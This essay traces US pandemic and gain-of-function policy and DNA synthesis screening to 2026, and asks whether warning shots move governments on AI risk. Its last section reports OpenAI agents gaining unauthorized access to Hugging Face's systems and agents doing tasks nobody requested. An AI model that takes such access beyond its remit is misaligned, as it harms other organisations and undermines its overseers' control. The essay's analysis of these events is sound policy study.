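Laboratory accidents then led the government to act, which the argument had not done. In the summer of 2014 a lapse at a CDC laboratory exposed workers to anthrax, the agency mistakenly shipped samples contaminated with bird flu, and smallpox samples turned up in a cardboard box at the NIH. None of these accidents involved altered viruses, but they showed that respected laboratories make mistakes. That autumn the government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it worked out new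 rules.

Virologists who defended the experiments said the work revealed which viruses could start a pandemic, so that governments would know what to watch for and which vaccines to develop. Some added that basic knowledge is valuable in ways nobody can predict. The defenders considered it far-fetched that a laboratory accident would cause a large outbreak. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who later directed science at the CDC's forecasting center, agreed that the chance was low but thought it higher than the virologists did. They also stressed that the whole public would bear the risk without consenting to it, unlike volunteers in a drug trial. And they doubted the benefits, because scientists have a poor record of predicting pandemics and can often learn similar things from weakened viruses or parts of a virus.

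Better estimates might have settled this, but there had been too few accidents to base them on. When Lipsitch presented his estimates at a workshop in 2015, Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had led one of the bird flu studies, replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The same objection applies to Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

The 2014 pause ended in 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a special committee. The new system seems to have changed little. The committee does not appear to have rejected any proposal outright, and officials never sent it a set of coronavirus studies involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The pause had not covered those studies either.

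### The 2024 policy

In January 2020, as scientists were first sequencing the new coronavirus, the health department asked its advisory board to review these rules. The board set the work aside because of the pandemic and resumed it about two years later. So a review was coming even without the pandemic, though nobody can know whether it would have led to much.

COVID-19 strengthened the critics' case regardless of where the virus came from. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two of the best-known defenders of gain-of-function research, conceded in August 2020 that the critics had been right about how unprepared the world was. COVID-19 also showed that the rules were too narrow. They focused on germs that kill a large share of the people they infect, but COVID-19 killed millions because it spread so easily, even though it kills only a small share. The board's first draft, in autumn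 2022, therefore proposed reviewing work on less lethal pathogens too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

CHS staff pushed for this kind of change. Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero wrote *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* with Lipsitch, Relman and others, and *Science* published it in December 2022 (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022). The next month the board unanimously backed a review of any research that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen with pandemic potential. Inglesby welcomed this wording because he thought an experiment's likely result mattered more than the germ it started with. His group also wanted the public to see an assessment of the risks and benefits before the work began, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

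About 150 virologists warned that needless rules could leave humanity more vulnerable to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who works with Inglesby at CHS, also thought the proposals were too vague and feared they could cover the kind of research that led to the Ebola vaccine. The center had no single position that could be attributed to its funder's money.

When the White House asked for comments, Inglesby, Cicero, Lipsitch, Relman and Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins sent detailed answers with 22 other signatories (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023), in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*). The final policy, released in May 2024, replaced a short list of dangerous germs with broad categories but kept exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance that the board had wanted to end. Inglesby called it "a big and important step forward"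 and Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Even Gronvall was cautiously optimistic. For a short time, most specialists on both sides found the same rules acceptable.

### Trump's ban

The 2024 policy never took effect as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that it was due to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of recklessness and treated COVID-19 as proof of the danger.

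The deadline passed in September without a new policy, and Reason (2025) found signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research. The White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one.

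Work that only might have such results needs a review. The scientist and a committee at the university first weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the experiment within the rules. A new national board then has about 90 days to advise the agency that would fund the work. Scientists must declare when their work raises no such concern, and the board may audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year. A scientist or a whole institution can lose federal funding for up to five years if the rules are broken.

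| What critics of the old rules wanted | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend on the likely result, not on a list of germs | Broad categories of pathogens | Any biological agent |
| An independent body to judge risky work | None | One national board, which only advises |
| Control of privately funded work | Encouraged at institutions with federal grants | Those institutions must report it; a full ban would need a law |
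| More openness | Little detail for the public | Yearly public report on the board's advice |

On paper, Trump gave the critics more of what they wanted than Biden had. But Lipsitch, who by then had moved to Stanford, said the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His worry is understandable, because whether an experiment is banned or merely needs review depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" or only a possible one. Officials are also asked, in a footnote, to weigh medical benefits, even though the ban itself is absolute. Gronvall, who had been hopeful in 2024, now thought the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease.

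The first effects support some of these complaints. About half of the 40 projects that the government had halted since 2025 were on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is very different from the global catastrophes that effective altruists feared. Microbiologists' main professional society said the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the Minnesota center that Michael Osterholm directs.

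Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish their guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees. Halted projects cannot resume until the guidance and the national board are in place. In October the NIH also revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred its scientists from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers called contrary to the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-founded the EA-funded group SecureBio, had argued for years against hunting for such viruses.

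### Who changed the rules

EA money probably had some effect on the 2024 policy. It funded much of the work of CHS, whose director was among the most active supporters of stricter rules, and the final text resembled what he had asked for. But Lipsitch and Relman had been arguing for stricter rules since the bird flu studies, about four years before Open Philanthropy entered biosecurity, and had helped bring about the 2014 pause without its support. The advisory board had also proposed wider rules before the article in *Science* appeared, though Lipsitch and his colleagues had sent the board comments a month before its first draft.

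The pandemic made the White House and Congress pay attention to risky pathogen research. *Science* reported that COVID-19 and concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan spurred the new rules (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Congress had ordered a review of the policy in 2022. My best guess is that without the pandemic the board would have recommended something milder, and officials would have taken longer to act on it.

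Experts had much less influence on the 2025 order. Trump and his allies believed that the virus came from a laboratory, and many of their voters agreed. That was enough to justify a ban, even though the virus's origin is still uncertain. Jay Bhattacharya, the lockdown critic who became head of the NIH, stood with Trump in the Oval Office when the president signed the order. When the policy finally appeared, Bhattacharya presented it as fulfilling a promise from his confirmation hearing (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

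Neither the order nor the policy names an existential-risk researcher or any other outside expert, but that alone proves little, since such documents rarely do. The ban on creating mirror organisms, a hypothetical form of mirror-image life, comes closest to reflecting these researchers' thinking, because Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program has worked on the subject. No government had formally outlawed this research before, according to Huxiu, and scientists still disagree about whether a ban is premature. But concern about mirror life became public in late 2024 and did not stem from COVID-19.

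*The New Atlantis* draws a lesson from the virologists' defeat that also applies to their critics, which is that neither side could control the result once the issue became partisan. The two sides had argued for a decade in journals and on government panels, and few voters had heard of the subject. Trump then discarded a compromise that specialists had spent years working on, the day before it was due to start. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the attention to misuse in Trump's order but warned that the order threatened research the country needs.

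Effective altruists were divided as well. Some newcomers wanted to ban all gain-of-function research. People who worked on the rules in government answered that the term is too vague to put into law, that some of the work is useful, and that calls for a ban alienated the virologists whose cooperation they needed. The 2026 ban is closer to what the newcomers wanted, but there is no sign that they persuaded anyone in the Trump administration.

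### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can send a DNA sequence to a company that will make it for them. This saves laboratories a lot of work, but someone could in principle order part of a dangerous pathogen. To try to prevent that, the company screens each order. It compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it, and keeps a record. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that government guidance asks the same of firms that sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

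Screening of synthetic DNA orders also began long before effective altruists took it up. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and within a few years companies had software to check orders. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a series of reactions by government and industry. A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their rivals can skip.

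The first real requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which told officials to write screening rules to reduce the risk of people misusing advanced AI. White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed in April and said that scientists with federal research money would have to buy from companies that screen. CHS then published guides and sample forms to help companies comply (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). This work made the center useful to both officials and industry.

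Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but kept the idea of screening synthetic DNA orders. His order on virus research gave officials 90 days to revise the 2024 framework, but they took 18 months. The White House issued the new, stricter policy on November 5, 2026. Scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and try to fool it, whereas the old framework mostly trusted companies to vouch for themselves. Benchtop DNA synthesizers must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. Companies must keep records for at least eight years, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

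The U.S. DNA screening policy still applies only to people who take federal money for life sciences research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two of NTI's biosecurity staff, points out that private laboratories can still buy from companies that do not screen, and that a later president could rewrite the policy. Only Congress can extend the requirement to buyers without federal funding.

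| Where | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010 | Guidance | Nobody |
| United States, April 2024 | Framework tied to research grants | Scientists with federal funding |
| United States, November 2026 | National policy with testing and penalties | Recipients of federal life sciences money |
| United States, bills in both chambers | Screening for all suppliers | Nobody unless Congress passes one |
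| Britain, October 2024 | Guidance | Nobody |
| European Union, December 2025 | Proposed biotechnology law | Nobody until its governments and parliament approve it |

The leading American bill comes from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers screen its orders, and would send auditors to check (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). NTI hopes Congress will combine the Senate and House bills and pass the result in 2027.

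The rest of the world is further behind. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. Many countries have never considered screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could help more than their limited reach suggests, because foreign companies that want American customers may have to follow them.

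### How AI gave biosecurity specialists a new way in

Chatbots gave officials a new reason to listen to people who worried about engineered pathogens. A chatbot that could coach a beginner might weaken Filippa Lentzos's objection that weapons made from such pathogens are too hard for terrorists to produce. This concern did not depend on where COVID-19 came from.

Jason Matheny, by then president of RAND, testified to Congress in 2023 about the dangers of AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons. He had a master's degree in public health and a background in intelligence and technology (U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography*). In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's AI order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

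That is better evidence of effective altruist influence than anything in the history of the virus research rules. A former Oxford existential-risk researcher ran RAND, the movement's main funder had just paid for its work on the subject, and the order contained a measure that biosecurity specialists had wanted for years. It is still unclear how much RAND contributed to the DNA provision, because officials had published guidance on screening since 2010 and could have added the provision on their own.

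Early evidence of the danger was thin. In January 2024 RAND reported no significant difference between the biological attack plans that teams made with chatbots' help and those made with the internet alone. Later results were more worrying. In 2025 SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology problems, on which an OpenAI model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who tried questions in their own specialties. Doing well on a written test is not the same as making a virus in a laboratory, but people could no longer assume that only experts could solve such problems.

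Tests like this gave biosecurity specialists a role in AI development that barely existed in 2020. AI companies needed people who could judge whether an answer was dangerous, write questions to test a model's abilities, and decide which requests it should refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that covers biological risks, and it has offered up to $50,000 to people who find ways around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation.

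A company can change these safeguards whenever it likes, so they are a weaker gain than a law. But they came quickly and directly address the misuse that effective altruists feared. The government has been more hesitant about AI. Its 2026 policy on virus research exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House promised only that a group of officials would monitor the field, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

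AI companies also joined the campaign for DNA screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Two think tanks organized the letter, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, which Open Philanthropy has funded. The signatories warned that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that had kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

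The letter was easy for them to sign, because the law they wanted would regulate somebody else's industry. But several DNA manufacturers that would have to do the screening also signed, including Twist Bioscience. They already check orders and would like their competitors to bear the same cost. Guarding Against Pandemics never had partners like these when it lobbied for the $30 billion, because it was asking for government spending rather than a rule that some of its supporters would have to follow.

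Some of Biden's pandemic officials have also moved into AI. Beth Cameron, who rebuilt the White House's health security office, and Ashish Jha, who coordinated the response to COVID-19, both contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author was Biden's homeland security adviser. *Deterrence by Resilience* uses COVID-19 to show where disease monitoring failed, but much of its chapter on prevention covers general-purpose AI models, biological data and specialized AI tools for biology.

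### COVID-19 or AI

The new controls on virus research resulted mostly from COVID-19. Suspicion that a laboratory caused the pandemic turned a technical review into a ban, and AI had almost no part in it. Effective altruists had little influence on the controls. They funded some of the experts behind the 2024 policy, but Trump replaced it for his own reasons.

Both AI and COVID-19 shaped the rules on DNA screening. Fear of AI led to the first requirement in 2023, and much of the push for a law has since come from AI companies. Yet the White House issued the stricter policy of November 2026 under Trump's order on virus research, which cites COVID-19 and does not mention AI. Without the pandemic, Biden's AI order would probably still have included screening, though a Republican president might have dropped it with the rest of the order. If chatbots had not improved so fast, screening might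 well have remained voluntary, as it was for the first three years after COVID-19 appeared.

The specialists owe their place in AI companies almost entirely to what the companies' models could do, though COVID-19 may have drawn some of them into the field and made executives quicker to imagine a pandemic. EA ties seem to have mattered more at these companies than in the pandemic response. In 2021 Biden could choose from hundreds of people who understood epidemics, and he mostly chose experts without such ties. In 2023 far fewer people had thought seriously about both AI and biological weapons, and effective altruists had been paying some of them to do so for years.

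## What AI risk advocates infer from the record

People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have watched pandemic policy closely. Many of them had hoped that a warning shot, meaning a disaster short of the worst case, would move governments to prevent the worst. COVID-19 looked like a warning shot for biological risks. If it did not lead to good policy, an early AI disaster might not either.

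### Soares's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Nate Soares, who in 2022 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Writing online as So8res (2022) in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalled telling effective altruists in early 2021 to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, because it was a practice run for AI.

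Soares wrote on October 6, 2022, that despite "valiant effort", advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments were still funding dangerous experiments and putting little money into vaccines. He thought pandemics were by far an easier case than AI. COVID-19 had already killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, while the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. Governments often fund risky virus research themselves, and in his telling only a few curious scientists wanted it, whereas AI companies have enormous economic reasons to rush ahead.

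He concluded that a warning shot from AI would probably not produce an adequate response either. He thought anyone who expected otherwise had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

### How the premises have aged

Soares's "approximately nothing" was too strong even when he wrote it. The CDC's forecasting center had opened six months earlier, and Congress had provided $10 billion for preparedness in 2021. But the $30 billion request, the main thing American advocates had lobbied for, had finally failed two months before he wrote. By the end of that year Congress had also created a permanent White House pandemic office and ordered an assessment of existential risks, though Soares could fairly have replied that neither would stop a pandemic.

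Soares's main example was gain-of-function research, which he doubted governments could agree to ban. In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. This shows that a government can respond forcefully to a disaster six years later, for reasons that have little to do with expert advice. But it is narrower than the worldwide ban he had in mind, and it is poor evidence that experts had gained influence, because it replaced rules they preferred.

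The weakest premise is that effective altruists made a "valiant effort". One effective altruist asked whether anybody could name the campaigns, or even the policy papers, that had supposedly failed. A reader of Soares's post said they had never heard of an effective altruist project to stop gain-of-function research. Another replied that this was itself bad news, because a community that does not attempt an easy win is unlikely to manage a hard one. That criticism of effective altruists may be right, but it is little evidence about governments.

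Soares was right that no rich industry opposed pandemic advocates, but they still lost the $30 billion when so few voters were asking for it. AI risk advocates face much stronger opponents, but they may find it easier to interest voters, because people already use AI and worry about their jobs.

### The replies to Soares

Several readers objected that governments sometimes act forcefully. The United States rebuilt its airport security and much of its intelligence system after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments and companies spent heavily to fix the Y2K bug, a flaw in how old software stored dates, before it could cause a disaster. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. One reader thought forceful action depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether the harm comes suddenly, whether a response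 is ready, and whether someone can tell a good story about it.

The September 11 attacks also support a gloomier view. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former counterterrorism official cited them as an example of how people take warnings seriously only after a catastrophe makes their meaning clear. The reaction to the attacks was also partly misdirected, since it helped lead to the invasion of Iraq, which had no part in them. AI risk advocates want a particular response, and a frightened government could easily choose a different one.

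Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, so COVID-19 is only one example and not overwhelming evidence. He thought this might justify a 10% hope of sensible policy on AI. Others looked for harder problems that governments had solved. One suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons, but the superpowers had strong reasons to keep those weapons from everyone else. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but a great many people want AI.

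Some effective altruists with policy experience thought Soares had judged too early. Campaigners normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way. The 2022 law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices owed a good deal to an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Effective altruists had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years, and most were junior. By the next crisis, they would know more people and hold better jobs. Soares had anticipated this reply and had some sympathy for it, though he doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. The record since then fits the slower timetable fairly well, but that is little comfort to anyone who expects dangerous AI in less than six to ten years.

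Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that most of these objections missed the point. Soares believed that controlling AI would be harder than anything a government had ever done, not that governments never do anything right. Governments would therefore have to exceed their past best, and a plan that depends on this needs some evidence that advocates can make a government perform unusually well. COVID-19 was the closest available test, and advocates had not even brought pandemic policy up to the standard of the Y2K response.

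This is a better argument than the original, because a few successes don't refute it. But it depends on an assumption about how hard AI is to control, which evidence about pandemics can't test. If governments could help a great deal with measures they already know how to take, they would not need to do better than they ever have. A reader called LawrenceC argued this, giving sanctions against China as an example. On October 7, 2022, the day after Soares's post, the United States announced sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Another reader had doubts about governments taking AI seriously in this way, because a government that sees AI as a contest with China may want to build it faster.

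Two readers estimated the chance that a warning shot would help. Thomas Larsen thought that if one happened, there was an 80% chance that AI developers and others would shift toward safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough, for a combined 56%. Oliver Habryka, the grantmaker who was skeptical of policy work, offered to bet against the 80%. A forecaster called elifland gave a 50% chance that advocates would have a good plan, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that it would then prevent disaster, for a combined chance of less than 1%. The two estimates answered slightly different questions, because elifland assumed that AI would otherwise end in catastrophe. Even so, people who agreed about most of the facts clearly still disagreed after COVID-19 about how much a warning shot would help.

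### The panic that did not come

Biosecurity experts had based their plans on the panic-neglect cycle, in which spending on preparedness jumps after an outbreak and then falls. They expected a surge of money, so they worried about how to prepare for more than a repeat of COVID-19 and how to stop politicians from diverting the money once memories faded. Ord said in February 2024 that even the panic stage had not happened, and that spending on defenses against future pandemics had been disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Public unity had lasted only a few months, which left little time to act.

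Ord's description is slightly too bleak, given the $10 billion from Congress and the money that governments gave CEPI. More accurately, governments panicked about the current disease, spending trillions of dollars on COVID-19 and its economic damage and very little on future threats. An AI disaster could likewise lead to little spending on preventing the next one if officials focus on repairing the damage and compensating victims.

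Neglect followed the pandemic, as expected. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, Joi (February 2026) interviewed an expert on warnings who thought the world was already forgetting those lessons, as urgency faded and people came to see the risks as normal.

### Pandemics and AI compared

Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, have made the most detailed recent attempt to draw lessons for AI from COVID-19. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares the pandemic with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. In the financial crisis, banks failed in every major economy at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. New international rules on bank capital followed. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and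 disrupted British hospitals. Britain then strengthened its defenses, but little changed internationally.

Wilkinson and her colleagues treat the international response to COVID-19 as a failure to avoid repeating. The pandemic was far bigger than the WannaCry ransomware attack, but countries argued about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, and WHO could not make them cooperate. The team infers that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

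This is plausible, and it fits what happened after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, when governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months through an existing UN agency. But WHO was also an existing institution with decades of experience, and three case studies are too few to establish which of four conditions matters most.

The team also advises governments to draft agreements before a crisis, citing an amendment to the ozone treaty that diplomats had ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. The pandemic record supports this advice for cheap measures, such as the forecasting center that CHS had already planned. But a detailed plan was not enough to win money for faster vaccines.

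AI differs from pandemics in several ways that matter for this comparison:

| | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Every government has dealt with epidemics | Nobody has dealt with AI that escapes control on a large scale |
| Existing agencies | Health agencies with staff, laws and budgets | Mostly new institutes with few powers |
| Opposition | Rival claims on the budget; virologists on research rules | Some of the richest companies in the world |
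| Party politics | Bitter division within months | Supporters and critics in both American parties |
| Speed | Vaccines took about a year, new laws longer | Models can improve greatly before a law takes effect |
| Forecast and event | The disaster was not the engineered attack that effective altruists feared most | AI agents have acted without permission, roughly as advocates feared |

Familiarity with epidemics helped pandemic advocates less than one might expect, because officials assumed that their influenza plans would be enough. With AI, officials cannot point to existing plans as a reason not to act, but no agency has the staff to carry out a new plan either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* offers a more hopeful precedent. An early computer worm that its author had not meant to do harm, a small and puzzling incident, led the Pentagon's research agency to set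 up the first emergency response team for computers.

Party politics may be the most important difference. CHS and NTI tried hard to stay out of partisan fights, but COVID-19 caused one. AI has not divided Americans as clearly along party lines. The Center for AI Safety reports that in 2025 more than 50,000 people, including prominent figures on the left and the right, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public supports it.

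Memories of COVID-19 could still turn some people against AI risk advocates. Conservatives who think that experts exaggerated the virus and imposed needless lockdowns see a familiar pattern when new experts warn of a new emergency. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with threats from AI. He noted that President Trump and Lina Khan, a prominent regulator under Biden, had recently said much the same. Others use the pandemic to stress the danger of AI. In *Preparedness*, Vighi (2026) quoted Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, as saying that cyberattacks using AI could prove "as dramatic as Covid". Vighi distrusts such talk and thinks that preparedness can protect the economic system that created the risk.

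### Influence before any disaster

AI risk advocates gained access to governments sooner than one would expect from the pandemic comparison. In a 2024 talk, Ord called the previous 16 months an amazing shift. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, said they were deeply worried about what they had helped create, and many leading figures in the field signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By the end of 2023, Biden had signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at a British summit, and the United States and Britain had each announced an AI safety institute.

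In a little over a year, people who had warned about AI got much of what people who had warned about pandemics wanted from COVID-19, including new public bodies and attention from heads of government. They got it even though no AI system had caused anything like a pandemic, which weakens the idea that influence comes from having a disaster prove you right.

ChatGPT only loosely matched what AI risk advocates had warned about. It arguably proved them right that AI was improving quickly, but Ord's book had focused on AI agents that pursue their own goals, and he acknowledged that the new chatbots were not inherently agents. ChatGPT seems to have mattered mainly because anyone could try it and see that something had changed, whereas few people can examine an engineered virus firsthand.

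AI risk advocates had two other advantages. Officials in Washington were already paying attention to AI because they saw it as a contest with China. Some of the loudest warnings also came from people who had built the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and a minister could dismiss these less easily than a think tank's report on extinction. By contrast, the virologists who made viruses more dangerous mostly defended their work.

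The access did not last everywhere. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and in March 2026 Wilkinson and her colleagues still thought the US government preferred to shield the industry from any regulation. They expected rapid progress on international rules only after a crisis.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This crisis was tiny compared with COVID-19, but its cause was much clearer. It also resembled what AI risk advocates had predicted more closely than COVID-19 resembled an engineered attack.

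Politicians responded quickly. In June, a draft bill from a House Democrat and a House Republican would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23, after the break-in, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

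Talk of existential risk also reached people who had not been natural allies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, cited such warnings when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties demanded information, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked their questions to a growing fear in Washington that AI could escape human control.

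In 2022, Habryka had predicted a weaker reaction because he thought people would explain away an AI warning shot by blaming a bad chief executive instead of AI in general. This partly happened. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders reckless, and that at a hearing on September 30 he argued mainly that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted to hold AI developers to product liability standards. That could make companies more careful, but it would do little about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

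Other readers of Soares's post had hoped that a warning shot would change AI companies, whatever governments did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thought it would make the risk clear and lead to more work on safety. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which is good evidence for his view. But they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They needed this help because no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' response therefore still depended on the response of governments, which Soares had doubted.

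In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the letter showed more support for preventing catastrophe than people had realized. He also noted that its organizers had worded it carefully, asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown and not spelling out the full threat. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, which they had passed without waiting for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, went further in September and called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace (New York State Assembly (2026)).

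It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused, because AI had also improved strikingly that summer. Axios attributes much of the interest in a slowdown to those advances. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI had paused training twice since July as it and other companies investigated many more cases of agents doing things nobody had asked for.

The White House was slower to move. As late as mid-September, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that the White House, Congress and the companies had made no serious effort to control AI. Parekh quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtime researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, as saying there were "no adults in this room." On September 29, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day, the vice president praised the administration's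 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Within about two months the policy had become stricter. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration was by then in effect approving advanced models before release. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow.

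This is already more than pandemic advocates got from Congress in the first months after COVID-19 arrived, and it followed a far smaller event. Soares could still be right, because he predicted that governments would respond inadequately, not that they would do nothing. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider much too long given the pace of AI. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but to pass a bill they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In 2021, pandemic funding also made it into a House bill, but Congress later dropped the funding.
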